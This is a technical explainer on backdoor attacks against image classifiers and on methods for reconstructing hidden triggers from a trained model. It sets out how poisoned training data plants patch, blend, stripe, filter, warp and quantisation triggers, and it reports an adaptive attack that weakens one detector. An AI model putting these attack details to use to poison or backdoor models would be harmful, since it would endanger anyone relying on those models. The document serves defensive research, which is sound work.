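# Searching image classifiers for backdoor triggers with learned input transformations

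## What is a backdoor trigger, and how can a model be searched for one?

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that gives an image one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker trains into the network. A backdoored model labels ordinary images about as accurately as a clean model, one that nobody has tampered with. But when an image contains the trigger, a feature the attacker chose in advance, the model outputs the attacker's chosen target label, largely regardless of what the image shows. Trigger inversion is the attempt to reconstruct the trigger from the trained network and a few clean images.

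A trigger can be any operation on an image, not just an object added to it, so we can write it as a function $F$ that turns a clean image $x$ into a triggered image $F(x)$. If $f$ is the backdoored model, $y$ the correct label and $c$ the target label, the attacker wants both $f(x) = y$ and $f(F(x)) = c$.

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a customer who pays someone else to train a network and then checks its accuracy on held-back images. The dishonest trainer adds the trigger to some of the training images, changes their labels to the ones it wants, and trains as normal. With handwritten digits and a trigger of one bright pixel in the corner, the network's error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network, and it missed the attacker's chosen label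 on at most 0.09% of triggered images. The customer's check passes because none of the held-back images has the bright pixel. Gu and his co-authors also trained a traffic-sign detector to label stop signs as speed-limit signs when a yellow square was present. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a Post-it note on it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

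The attacker does not have to run the training. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added around 50 images to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000, without knowing the model or the other images. The trained model then identified more than 90% of their triggered images as the target person.

That last percentage is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target label. The ASR can depend on whether it includes images that already belong to the target class. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a 2025 survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, defines it over the whole test set, which includes those images. With ten equally common classes, a trigger that did nothing would then score about 10% on an accurate model.

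### Seven triggers

The relevant attacks differ mainly in $F$. Settings given without another source are those used in *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023), a trigger-inversion method designed to handle many trigger types.

**Patch.** The attacker overwrites a few fixed pixels with fixed colours:

$$F(x) = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t$$

Here $m$ is the mask, which is 1 where the patch sits and 0 elsewhere, $t$ is the pattern of colours, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The UNICORN experiments use a yellow 3 by 3 square in the upper right corner.

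**Blend.** The attacker mixes the whole image with a fixed picture, a cartoon cat for example: $F(x) = (1-\alpha)x + \alpha t$, with a small $\alpha$ so that the picture stays faint. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) gives one formula for patch and blend together:

$$F(x) = (1-m)\odot x + (1-\alpha)\, m\odot x + \alpha\, m\odot t$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the patch, and setting $m = 1$ everywhere gives the blend.

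**Sinusoidal signal (SIG).** The attacker adds faint stripes to an image, $F(x) = x + v$, where $v = \Delta \sin(2\pi n j / w)$ in column $j$ of an image $w$ pixels wide. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, used strength $\Delta = 20$ and $n = 6$ cycles on traffic signs. They added the stripes only to training images that already belonged to the target class, so a person inspecting the data would find no mislabelled images. This approach needs more poisoned images than an attack that also changes labels. In their digit tests, the attack weakened rapidly once fewer than 20% of the target class carried the signal, and on traffic signs the stripes often had to be stronger at test time than in training.

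**Filter.** The attacker runs the whole image through a photo filter. The three in the UNICORN experiments are Instagram's 1977, Kelvin and Moon.

**Warp (WaNet).** The attacker bends the image slightly, as if someone had printed it on rubber and tugged at it. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, draw random offsets at a 4 by 4 grid of control points, scale them to a strength of 0.5, interpolate them smoothly to the size of the image and clip them so that nothing is sampled from outside the frame. The result is a displacement field $D$, which stays the same for every image:

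$$F(x)(i,j) = x\big((i,j) + D(i,j)\big)$$

When the sampling point falls between pixels, the warp averages the neighbouring pixels. People misjudged 28% of the images in a test of this attack, against 2.6% to 7.7% for four older attacks. Networks trained only on clean and warped images tended to learn pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp itself, and an existing detector (Neural Cleanse, below) could expose them. So Nguyen and Tran also trained on correctly labelled images warped with a randomly disturbed version of the warping field, so that only the exact warp triggers the backdoor. Implementations under the same name vary. *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a warp whose control grid changes with each image.

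In a quantisation attack, the attacker reduces the number of colour levels in an image. *BppAttack* (2022) rounds each colour value to the nearest one in a smaller palette and hides the resulting banding with Floyd–Steinberg dithering, which spreads the rounding error over neighbouring pixels. At 5 bits per channel, each channel has 32 levels instead of the usual 256.

An **input-aware dynamic trigger** uses a second network, a generator $G$, to compute a new pattern for each image, so $F(x)$ is $x$ stamped with $G(x)$. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) includes some training images that carry a pattern computed for a different image but keep their correct label, so the classifier learns to ignore patterns computed for other images. Another loss term penalises the generator for producing similar patterns for dissimilar images. Without it, the generator produces the same trigger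 for every image. This is the standard example of a sample-specific trigger, one that does not work when copied from one image to another.

### What the defender has to work with

The defender in this setting has received a trained model, perhaps from a contractor or a public repository. In the UNICORN experiments, the defender has the model's weights and ten correctly labelled clean images per class. For CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, that is 100 images, compared with 50,000 in the training set.

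The defender does not have the training data, so cannot search it for poisoned images. The defender also has no triggered image and does not know the target label or whether a backdoor exists. Some defences require much more information. The filtering method of Chatterjee and colleagues needs sample images that already carry the attack's triggers, which they call a near-oracle assumption. Trigger inversion is attractive largely because it does not need such images.

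### Neural Cleanse

Most later searches start from the method in *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, which treats a backdoor as a shortcut to a label. Making a clean model label every image "frog" would normally require changing much of each image, but in a model backdoored toward "frog", a change no bigger than the trigger is enough. The defender can therefore search, for each label, for the smallest fixed change that pushes all images into that label, and then look for a label whose change is suspiciously small.

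For one candidate label $c$, the search solves

$$\min_{m,\,t}\; \ell\big(c,\; f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot t)\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1 \quad \text{for } x \in X$$

where $X$ is the defender's set of clean images.

The expression inside $f$ is the patch formula again, but now the mask and the pattern are unknowns. The mask has one value per pixel, shared by the colour channels. A real patch's mask would contain only 0s and 1s, but here the values can lie anywhere from 0 to 1 so that gradient descent can adjust them in small steps.

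The loss $\ell$ is cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, and is low when the model assigns the altered images to $c$. The same $m$ and $t$ must work for all the images in $X$, whereas in an ordinary adversarial attack the attacker computes a separate perturbation for each image and needs no backdoor.

The last term, $\|m\|_1$, penalizes size by summing the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels overwritten. Without this penalty, the search could succeed by painting a complete frog over every picture. The weight $\lambda$ controls how strongly the penalty counts, and in *Neural Cleanse* Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images still flip to $c$.

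The defender doesn't know the target label, so the search runs once for each label. A ten-class model yields ten candidate triggers and ten mask sizes. The search may well find a successful mask for each label, so a high success rate isn't evidence of a backdoor by itself. The defender looks for that evidence by comparing the mask sizes.

The method makes that comparison using the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the mask sizes from their own median. A label's anomaly index is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by 1.4826 times the MAD. If the sizes follow a bell curve, the constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations. The method flags a label if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

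A 3 by 3 patch on a 32 by 32 image covers 9 of 1,024 pixels, or 0.9%, so the attacker's mask has size 9. Suppose the search on a ten-class model finds masks of size 9 for one label and 58, 62, 65, 70, 74, 77, 81, 88 and 95 for the rest (invented numbers). The median is 72 and the MAD is 9.5, which the constant scales to about 14.1. The smallest mask is 63 below the median, which gives its label an index of about 4.5, and the method flags that label. The label with the mask of size 95 has an index of about 1.6.

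The small-mask assumption is a problem for blended triggers. The formula can represent a blend with $\alpha = 0.2$ by setting every mask value to 0.2, but that mask has size $0.2 \times 1{,}024 \approx 205$, more than twenty times the size of the patch's mask, so the penalty pushes the search away from it.

The method did well on the patches it was built for. Wang and colleagues ran it on six backdoored models, four of their own and two from an earlier attack. All six had an index above 3, while the matching clean models all stayed below 2. The method was somewhat less precise at identifying the target label. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, it flagged the true target along with 23 labels that had no backdoor.

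The recovered triggers resembled the originals but did not match them. For a traffic sign model, the attackers' mask had size 16, and the search returned one of size 14.71 in the same place. For a face model with a 24 by 24 patch (size 576), it returned a mask of size 171.11. For the two models from the earlier attack, the recovered masks were in a different part of the image and were about six and eleven times smaller than the originals. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to the network, which may not learn the exact shape and colour of its trigger, and to the penalty on mask size, which prunes any pixels the backdoor doesn't need.

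Papers on trigger inversion separately report ASR-Inv, the attack success rate of the reconstructed trigger on images that weren't used in the search. A high ASR-Inv means that the reconstruction generalises beyond the few images it was fitted to, but not that it looks like the attacker's trigger. In the *Neural Cleanse* experiments, the reconstructed triggers succeeded slightly more often than the real ones, as expected, since they were optimised for success.

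Neural Cleanse is still a routine check. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a paper on attacks against pretrained image encoders, includes a version with 300 optimisation steps per class, a small extra penalty on ragged masks, and the same MAD-based ranking as the original.

### Why a warp does not fit

The patch formula cannot reproduce a warp across different images, whatever the value of $\lambda$. It computes each output pixel from the input pixel at the same position and two fixed numbers, the mask value and the pattern value there. A warp computes each output pixel from the neighbourhood. For example, a warp that shifts one spot by half a pixel replaces the pixel there with the average of itself and its right-hand neighbour. In one image both have brightness 0.5, so the warped value is 0.5. In another image the pixel is again 0.5 but the neighbour is 0.9, so the warped value is 0.7. The patch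 formula gives $(1-m)\cdot 0.5 + m\,t$ in both cases, so no choice of $m$ and $t$ reproduces the warp on both images. Across a whole photograph, the warp changes clear sky very little and sharp edges a lot, and the edges are in different places in each photograph. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, attribute the failure of earlier inversion methods on such triggers to the assumption that the trigger is a static pattern in the input. UNICORN keeps the mask and the pattern but applies them in another representation of the image, which it learns during the search.

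## How did trigger searches move from pixel patches to functions of the image?

Neural Cleanse cannot reproduce a photo filter or a warp because the change to each pixel depends on the picture. To find such a trigger, the defender has to search over functions $F$ of the image instead of patches. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers did this in two ways. Some wrote down a formula suited to one type of trigger and learned its parameters. Others used a neural network as $F$ and restricted it based on the suspect model's internals.

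### A formula for filters

In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested their search on two Instagram filters. Nashville makes an image yellowish and raises its contrast, and Gotham makes it black and white with high contrast and a bluish tinge.

ABS sweeps one inner neuron at a time through a range of activations, holding the rest of its layer fixed, and records the model's output scores. If one label's score rises far above the others on every clean image available, the backdoor may act through that neuron. ABS keeps the ten strongest candidates and, for each, searches for a change to the image that raises that neuron's activation while leaving the others in its layer roughly unchanged.

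For a patch, that change is the usual mask and pattern. For a filter, it is

$$F(x) = W \cdot [\,x,\ \text{maxpool}(x),\ \text{minpool}(x),\ \text{avgpool}(x)\,]$$

The brackets hold the image and three copies of it, which replace each pixel with the maximum, minimum and average, respectively, of the pixels around it. Liu and colleagues add the copies because many image filters use such local statistics. The search learns the weights $W$ and rewards a high SSIM (structural similarity, a score of how alike two images look, with 1 for identical images) between $x$ and $F(x)$, so that $F$ does not change the image too much.

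At each position in a colour image, $W$ mixes 12 numbers into 3, because the pixel and its local maximum, minimum and average each have three channels. This can reduce the blue, convert the image to grey, or exaggerate the difference between a pixel and its surroundings, but it cannot reproduce a warp. Suppose a pixel of brightness 0.5 has a neighbour of 0.5 on its left and one of 0.9 on its right. Swapping the neighbours leaves the pixel and its local maximum, minimum and average unchanged, so $F$ gives the same result. A warp that samples half a pixel to the right gives 0.7 before the swap and 0.5 after. The formula also has no constant term, so it cannot add a stripe to a black background. Liu and colleagues limit their claim to filters that a single layer of transformation can describe.

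Within that limit, the filters reconstructed in Liu and colleagues' own tests had an ASR-Inv of 90% to 100% on eight combinations of dataset and network, with one clean image per label. They compare these results with Neural Cleanse, which got 17% to 33% on filters even with the whole training set. But the ABS figure is the success rate of reconstructed triggers in models known to be backdoored, while the Neural Cleanse figure is the share of models in which it named the right target label. ABS also found "triggers" with success rates of up to 80% in clean CIFAR-10 models. Some looked like deer antlers and made the models classify other images as "deer".

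### A wider family for triggers that cover the image

In *DECK*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2022) sought one family to cover all triggers that change nearly every pixel, including filters, blends, stripes and warps. DECK is used for retraining rather than detection: it generates triggers so that the defender can train the model to ignore them. Generating them still requires a search for $F$, based on the assumption that the change to a pixel depends on the original values near it.

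DECK passes an image through four stages:

1. A normalisation layer rescales each colour channel to a learned mean and spread.
2. A fixed encoder, taken from a network pretrained on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), turns the image into feature maps.
3. A transformation layer cuts the feature maps into a grid of regions and applies a separately learned convolution to each region.
4. A fixed decoder turns the altered features back into an image.

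Tao and colleagues trained the decoder once, on ImageNet, and reused it for every suspect model. Each search therefore learns only the normalisation and the regional convolutions. The convolutions are regional because triggers like Instagram's Toaster filter colour pictures unevenly, leaving the middle dark orange and the edges lighter. A single convolution for the whole image produced a uniform colour change.

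The search minimises the classification loss for the target label, plus penalties that keep $F(x)$ close to $x$ in SSIM and in the encoder's features. Another penalty discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

To show what the transformation layer can express, Tao and colleagues work through a region of four pixels $x_0, \dots, x_3$, with one convolution as the encoder and no activation functions. Applying a kernel $u$ to the features then has the same effect as changing the first pixel by

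$$\delta_0 = (u_0 - 1)\,x_0 + u_1 x_1 + u_2 x_2 + u_3 x_3$$

With $u_0 = 0.8$ and the rest zero, the pixel dims by a fifth, as it might under a simple filter. With $u_0 = u_1 = 0.5$ and the rest zero, the pixel becomes the average of itself and its neighbour, which is the half-pixel warp. The analysis uses only one kernel per region, so it can only approximate a displacement that varies within a region.

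A patch does not fit this form, because it replaces a pixel with a fixed colour whatever was there, while every term in $\delta_0$ is a multiple of an original pixel. The smoothness penalty also works against a patch's sharp edges. Tao and colleagues put patches out of scope and leave them to an earlier method. SIG's stripes also seem hard to express in this form, since they add the same amount to a column whatever the image shows. But the full network has activation functions and many channels that the four-pixel analysis omits, and Tao and colleagues present SIG as a case that the regional convolutions can handle.

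Tao and colleagues' evidence is mostly about removing backdoors. Using 5% of the training data (2,500 images for CIFAR-10), DECK cut the average attack success rate of five attack types from 97.16% to 4.90%. When they used ABS's filter search for the same job, the average fell only to 41.38%. For SIG on CIFAR-10, ABS left a success rate of 85.29% and DECK left 3.97%, which fits the difference between the two formulas.

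Retraining can remove a backdoor even when the defender has not found its trigger. The ABS filter formula cannot express a warp, yet retraining on its filters cut the attack success rate of WaNet, a warping attack, from 99.55% to 1.88% on CIFAR-10. MOTH, which retrains on patch triggers, cut it to 0.62%, and DECK cut it to 0.64%. DECK's removal rates are therefore only weak evidence that it reconstructs the attacker's function.

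Searching a wider family of transformations also finds more triggers in models that nobody has attacked. In an ordinary ImageNet classifier, DECK found a change of colour tone that made it classify 96% of the validation images of one kind of fish as a bird.

A fixed family also leaves the defender to guess which type of trigger to look for. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reduced the guessing by sorting 20 published attacks into four classes for images and three for text, with a detector for each class, but an attacker can still invent an attack that fits none of them.

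### FeatureRE: a free network and a constraint on the features

Wang and colleagues introduced FeatureRE in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*. It replaces the formula for $F$ with a U-Net, a network that takes in an image and outputs another of the same size, with shortcut connections that preserve fine detail. A U-Net can represent filters, warps and patterns computed separately for each image. It can also represent many changes that have nothing to do with a backdoor, so the search needs some other restriction.

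Wang and colleagues take it from the feature layer, by default the last convolutional layer. Call the part of the model up to that layer $h$ and the rest $g$, so that $f(x) = g(h(x))$. Because the trigger has to work on any image, they expected a small group of neurons to take nearly the same values on every triggered image, and these values to decide the label regardless of the other neurons. To check, they backdoored CIFAR-10 networks with six attacks and selected the 3% of neurons that mattered most to each backdoor. Most triggered images had similar activations in those neurons, and clean images did not.

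As an invented example, suppose the feature layer had only three neurons, and two clean images had features $(2, 7, 0.3)$ and $(5, 1, 0.1)$. Adding the trigger changes the features to $(2, 6, 4.0)$ and $(5, 1, 4.1)$. The first two values still vary with the picture, but the third is now always about 4. The points whose third value is 4 form a flat sheet in three-dimensional space. Wang and colleagues call the same kind of set in a layer with more neurons a hyperplane.

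A mask $m'$ marks the neurons that the trigger controls, and a pattern $t'$ holds their values. These work like the $m$ and $t$ of a patch, but on the feature layer instead of the image. For a candidate target label $c$, FeatureRE solves

$$\min_{F,\,m'}\ \ell\big(c,\ g((1-m')\odot h(x) + m'\odot t')\big), \qquad t' = \operatorname{mean}\big(m'\odot h(F(X))\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \|F(x)-x\|\le\tau_1,\qquad \operatorname{std}\big(m'\odot h(F(X))\big)\le\tau_2,\qquad \|m'\|\le\tau_3$$

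To compute the loss, the search takes the features of an untransformed image, replaces the masked ones with their average over the transformed images, and runs the rest of the model on the result. In the three-neuron example, it would run $g$ on $(2, 7, 4.05)$ and check whether $g$ predicts the target label.

A direct search for $m'$ and $t'$, without $F$, could settle on activation values that no image produces, because activations, unlike pixel values, have no known range. Requiring $t'$ to come from the images $F(x)$ keeps the pattern tied to activations that an image can produce.

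The limit $\tau_1$ caps the mean squared error between $F(x)$ and $x$. Its default is 0.15 on normalised images, which for CIFAR-10 is a typical difference of about 20 brightness levels out of 255. $\tau_2$, by default 0.25, caps how much the masked activations vary between transformed images, which keeps them near the hyperplane. $\tau_3$ limits the mask to 5% of the feature layer.

The search updates $F$ and $m'$ in turn, for up to 400 rounds per candidate pair of source and target classes:

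1. With $m'$ fixed, it computes the loss, adds a penalty if $F(x)$ has moved too far from $x$ and another if the masked activations vary too much, and adjusts the weights of $F$ by gradient descent.
2. With $F$ fixed, it computes the loss again, adds a penalty if the mask is too large, and adjusts $m'$.

If the mixed features then produce the target label more than 80% of the time, FeatureRE marks the model as backdoored. This success rate is measured on overwritten features, not on the images $F(x)$. The two rates should be close if the hyperplane idea holds, but the threshold does not test this. Wang and colleagues then use a step from other work that tries to tell planted triggers from universal adversarial patterns, which are fixed changes that fool even a clean model. The detection results below therefore depend on both the search and this filter.

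### What FeatureRE achieved in 2022

Wang and colleagues tested FeatureRE with ten clean images per class on four datasets: handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. They report seven attacks but name eight. The 93% average detection accuracy they highlight covers three of the datasets and four of the attacks.

The CIFAR-10 comparison with ABS used 20 backdoored models for each attack. The number that each method missed was:

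| Trigger | ABS | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 2 | 0 |
| Nashville filter | 7 | 2 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 9 | 2 |
| Input-aware dynamic | 17 | 1 |

FeatureRE also flagged one of the 20 clean models in each test, and ABS flagged none. The gap is widest on the input-aware trigger. ABS missed seven models with the same filter that it had inverted almost perfectly in its own paper, perhaps because detection is harder than reconstruction or because a competitor ran ABS at default settings. Each model accounts for 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, so small differences between rows mean little.

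In smaller tests, FeatureRE's accuracy was 95% on SIG, 90% when each source class had its own target, and 85% on an attack that leaves the training labels correct. On ImageNet, it correctly classified nine of ten models in a test with ISSBA, an attack that hides a different faint noise pattern in each image. Accuracy fell markedly with fewer than ten clean images per class.

The feature mask can also be used to repair the model. Flipping the sign of the masked activations cut the average attack success rate from 96.76% to 0.26%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images.

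An attacker who knows the method can train against it. Wang and colleagues added a loss term that makes the trigger's features interact with the ordinary ones, and detection accuracy fell to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. The added term also lowered clean accuracy from 94.34% to 87.36% and the attack success rate from 99.98% to 93.67%, which they take as support for their account of how backdoors work. The backdoor still works at that success rate, though a buyer might well notice the lost accuracy.

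### A function without a description

When the search ends, the defender has the weights of a U-Net and a list of neurons. The neurons show where the model responds to the trigger, but not what the attacker did to the image. The defender can run $F$ on a few photographs, and a yellow square would probably be obvious in the results. But nothing in $F$ separates the pixels that the trigger replaces from those it leaves alone, so the search cannot favour small triggers the way Neural Cleanse does. It can only limit pixel distance, and a strong filter can exceed that limit while leaving the picture recognisable.

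Wang and colleagues followed FeatureRE with UNICORN, where they argue that earlier searches did not generalise because their formulations left out the space in which the attacker designed the trigger. This criticism is aimed mainly at searches for static pixel patterns. It applies to FeatureRE in a narrower sense, because FeatureRE's U-Net can imitate a trigger from any space but does not identify the representation of the image in which that trigger is a simple overwrite. UNICORN searches for that representation with two networks, one that converts the image into it and one that converts the image back after the overwrite.

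## How can patches, blends, filters and warps be written as one formula?

In UNICORN, Wang and colleagues define a trigger as a mask and a pattern applied in some representation of the image:

$$F(x) = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x) + m\odot t\big), \qquad \phi^{-1}(\phi(x)) = x$$

The input-space transformation $\phi$ converts the pixels into another list of numbers that describes the same image. The mask $m$ selects entries in that list, the pattern $t$ contains the values that replace them, and $\phi^{-1}$ converts the altered list back into pixels. The condition on the right ensures that the conversions alone, with an empty mask, leave every image unchanged.

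A black-and-white filter shows why this could help. An editing program can convert a photo into one brightness value and two colour values per pixel, and the filter then replaces all the colour values with zero, whatever the photo. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from the US research programme that funded UNICORN, describes every trigger in the same way, as a substitution of elements in some input space, such as frequency space.

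### The four spaces

Wang and colleagues sort the eight attacks in their experiments by the space in which the attacker makes the change:

| Space | Attacks | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Patch, blend, SIG stripes | The pixel values themselves |
| Signal | 1977, Kelvin and Moon filters | The whole image, through a signal-processing kernel |
| Feature | WaNet | An abstract feature of the image, in this case its geometry |
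| Numerical | BppAttack | The precision of the numbers that encode the image |

Wang and colleagues state that $\phi$ is the identity for pixel space, so it leaves the image unchanged. For the other spaces, they name the attacks but do not write $\phi$ down. The search does not need $\phi$ in advance because two U-Nets, $P$ and $Q$, learn to approximate $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$. Wang and colleagues justify this on the grounds that neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions.

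The definition is useful only if a suitable $\phi$ exists for each kind of trigger. For several kinds, one is easy to construct by hand. Of the representations below, only the identity for pixel-space attacks comes from the UNICORN paper, and the others are illustrations.

### Representations that work

For a patch, $\phi$ is the identity and the formula reduces to the one in Neural Cleanse. For example, a yellow square has the red, green and blue pattern values $(255, 255, 0)$. A pixel under the square has mask value 1, so it changes from, say, $(120, 80, 40)$ to $(255, 255, 0)$. A pixel outside the square has mask value 0 and stays the same.

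A blend also fits the same representation, using a fractional mask. When $m = 0.2$, a pixel of value 100 blended with a pattern value of 200 becomes $0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 200 = 120$.

The attacker can vary the strength of a blend after training. Chen and colleagues blended a Hello Kitty picture into 115 training images at a strength of 0.02. The backdoor worked on 37% of test images at strength 0.1 and on 83% at strength 0.2. When they gave their models the pattern picture alone, equivalent to $m = 1$, the models always output the target label. Many masks can therefore trigger the same backdoor, so a defender's search has no single correct $m$.

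For a greyscale filter, let $\phi$ replace the red, green and blue values of each pixel with a brightness $Y = 0.3R + 0.6G + 0.1B$ and two colour differences, $R - Y$ and $B - Y$. The pixel $(200, 100, 50)$ has brightness 125 and colour differences 75 and $-75$. The trigger overwrites both differences with 0 and keeps the brightness. Then $\phi^{-1}$ adds the differences to the brightness to get $R = B = 125$ and solves the brightness equation to get $G = 125$, so the pixel becomes grey. For every photo, the mask is 1 on the colour differences and 0 on the brightness.

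For quantisation to 5 bits, without rounding or dithering, $\phi$ can be the binary expansion of each pixel value. The mask covers the three lowest of every eight bits, and the pattern is all zeros. For example, 173 is 10101101 in binary, and overwriting its three lowest bits with zeros gives 10101000, which is 168.

*BppAttack* instead rounds to the nearest level, so 173 goes to level 21 (counting from 0), which has the value $255 \times 21/31 \approx 172.7$. The three-bit version only moves pixels down, by up to 7, while nearest-level rounding moves them up or down by at most about 4. This rounding also fits the formula if $\phi$ records each pixel's nearest level and the remainder. The value 173 becomes level 21 with remainder 0.3, and the trigger overwrites the remainder with 0. With dithering, $\phi$ can no longer treat each pixel separately.

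*FIBA* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2021), an attack on medical image models, has almost exactly the form of Wang and colleagues' definition. It uses the Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves ranging from broad gradients to fine ripples. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). The attacker blends the amplitudes of the broadest waves with those of a fixed trigger image, keeps every phase, and converts the result back into pixels.

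In the notation above, $\phi$ lists the amplitudes and phases, $t$ holds the amplitudes of the trigger image, and $m$ is 0.15 on the broad waves and 0 elsewhere. If a wave has amplitude 400 in the clean image and 1,000 in the trigger image, its new amplitude is $0.85 \times 400 + 0.15 \times 1{,}000 = 490$. The blended region spans a fifth of the spectrum's height and a fifth of its width, or 4% of the amplitudes. Converting back to an image spreads these changes over the whole picture. The content stays recognisable because people recognise images mostly from their phases.

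On photographs of skin lesions, the attack success rate was 99.53%, and accuracy on clean images was 85.43%, compared with 86.15% for a clean model. Feng and colleagues also trained the model to give the correct label when the amplitudes came from any of 1,000 other images, so that the backdoor would depend on their chosen $t$. Wang and colleagues cite FIBA as a backdoor in medical imaging but do not test it.

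### If the conversion works in both directions

The test of the definition that follows is an original derivation, not a result from the UNICORN paper or the attack papers.

An invertible function $\phi$ usually has two properties. Converting an image to a list of numbers and back returns the same image, so $\phi^{-1}(\phi(x)) = x$. Converting a list $z$ to an image and back returns the same list, so $\phi(\phi^{-1}(z)) = z$. Wang and colleagues call $\phi$ invertible but state only the first property. The representations above have both for the lists that their triggers produce, if we ignore values that fall outside the pixel range.

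Suppose that both properties hold, and apply the trigger repeatedly. The first application produces the list $(1-m)\odot\phi(x) + m\odot t$ and converts it into an image. The second application starts by converting that image back and, by the second property, gets exactly the same list. It then mixes in $t$ again. After $n$ applications,

$$\phi(F^n(x)) = (1-m)^n\odot\phi(x) + \big(1-(1-m)^n\big)\odot t$$

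where $F^n$ means $F$ applied $n$ times, and the powers of $1-m$ apply to each entry separately.

If the mask contains only 0s and 1s, $(1-m)^n$ equals $1-m$ and the second application changes nothing, so $F(F(x)) = F(x)$. This is true of a patch, since pasting a yellow square over an identical one has no effect, and of the greyscale filter. It is also true of quantisation with dithering, because after the first pass every pixel is already on one of the 32 levels and there is no rounding error left to spread. With a fractional mask, each repetition moves the masked entries closer to the pattern. The blended pixel goes from 100 to 120, 136 and 148.8, and approaches 200.

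A simple warp $F$ shifts every column of a 32-pixel-wide image one place to the right and moves the rightmost column to the left edge. Applying it 32 times restores the original image, so $F^{32}(x) = x$ for every such image $x$.

Setting $n = 32$ in the formula shows that this is impossible for any mask with values between 0 and 1. Where $m$ is greater than 0, $(1-m)^{32}$ is less than 1, so the formula gives back the original entry only if that entry already equals $t$. If this were true for every image $x$, blending in $t$ would change nothing, and $F(x) = x$. The shift does change images, so no $\phi$ that works in both directions can represent it.

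In the Fourier transform of an image, a sideways shift leaves all the amplitudes unchanged and adds an angle to each wave's phase that depends only on the wave. The attacker therefore applies the same change to every image, as in the other examples, but adds to the phase instead of overwriting it. Overwriting would set the phase to a fixed value and destroy the information about where that wave was in the picture.

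This is a weak objection to UNICORN as a practical tool, because an attacker would be unlikely to use a plain shift. For WaNet, Nguyen and Tran chose elastic warps over simple geometric changes such as shifts, since a photograph taken from a slightly different viewpoint already looks like a transformed version of another photograph. Ordinary pictures would therefore set off a backdoor that used such a change as its trigger.

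An elastic warp also averages neighbouring pixels, and the argument above does not rule out every warp that does so. Suppose the shift is half a pixel, again with wrap-around at the edges. Each pixel becomes the average of itself and a neighbour, so repetition blurs the rows and never restores them. If we split each row into waves, each application of the warp weakens a wave by a fixed proportion and turns its phase by a fixed angle. We can build a $\phi$ that turns each wave back by an angle calculated from its current strength, which cancels the turning and leaves only the weakening. The weakening is a fractional mask with pattern value 0, so this warp has a representation that works in both directions, although it is a contrived one. WaNet's displacement varies across the image and stops at the borders, so neither calculation shows whether WaNet itself has a similar representation.

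A filter that raises contrast is a more realistic example of a transformation that doesn't fit the formula. Suppose it moves every pixel value 20% further from middle grey, so that $F(x) = 128 + 1.2(x - 128)$, and cuts off the result at 0 and 255. Pixels of value 127 and 129 look the same to a person, but repeated filtering turns the first black and the second white. With a two-way $\phi$ and a mask between 0 and 1, repeating the formula's transformation leaves the unmasked entries alone and takes the masked ones to $t$. If $\phi$ and its inverse are also continuous, meaning that small changes in input cause only small changes in output, two nearly identical images must end up nearly identical, which the contrast filter violates. In pixel space, the filter would need a negative mask, $m = -0.2$ with $t = 128$.

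### Stripes and the size of the mask

Wang and colleagues place the SIG attack in pixel space, where $\phi$ is the identity, but the stripes that Barni and colleagues add do not fit the patch formula exactly. At the crest of a stripe of strength 20, pixel values of 100 and 200 become 120 and 220, so the gap between them stays at 100. The patch formula multiplies that gap by $1-m$, so $m$ would have to be 0, but then the pattern would have no effect.

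The misfit may not matter much in practice. If the pattern can take values outside the normal pixel range, $m = 0.01$ and $t = 2{,}100$ turn 100 into 120 and 200 into 219, which is very close. If the pattern has to stay between 0 and 255, the imitation is worse. The closest a crest can get while still turning 100 into 120 is roughly $m = 0.13$ with $t = 255$, which turns 200 into 207.

The SIG attack fits the general formula exactly in a space of exponentials, as long as no pixel reaches the ends of its range. For each pixel at a crest of the signal, let $\phi(x) = e^{-x/100}$. Adding 20 to the pixel multiplies $\phi(x)$ by $e^{-0.2}$, or about 0.82, which corresponds to a mask value of about 0.18 and a pattern value of 0. In the troughs, where the signal subtracts from the pixel, $e^{x/100}$ works the same way. The attack therefore belongs in this space rather than under the heading where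 Wang and colleagues put it.

The choice of $\phi$ also affects what the size of a mask means. For example, the blend of strength 0.2 has a large mask in pixel space, which hinders Neural Cleanse. Suppose instead that $\phi$ records each pixel's distance from its pattern value, raised to the power 0.1, with a minus sign if the pixel is below the pattern value. The pattern value then becomes 0. The blend reduces every distance by 20%, which reduces its tenth root by only about 2.2%.

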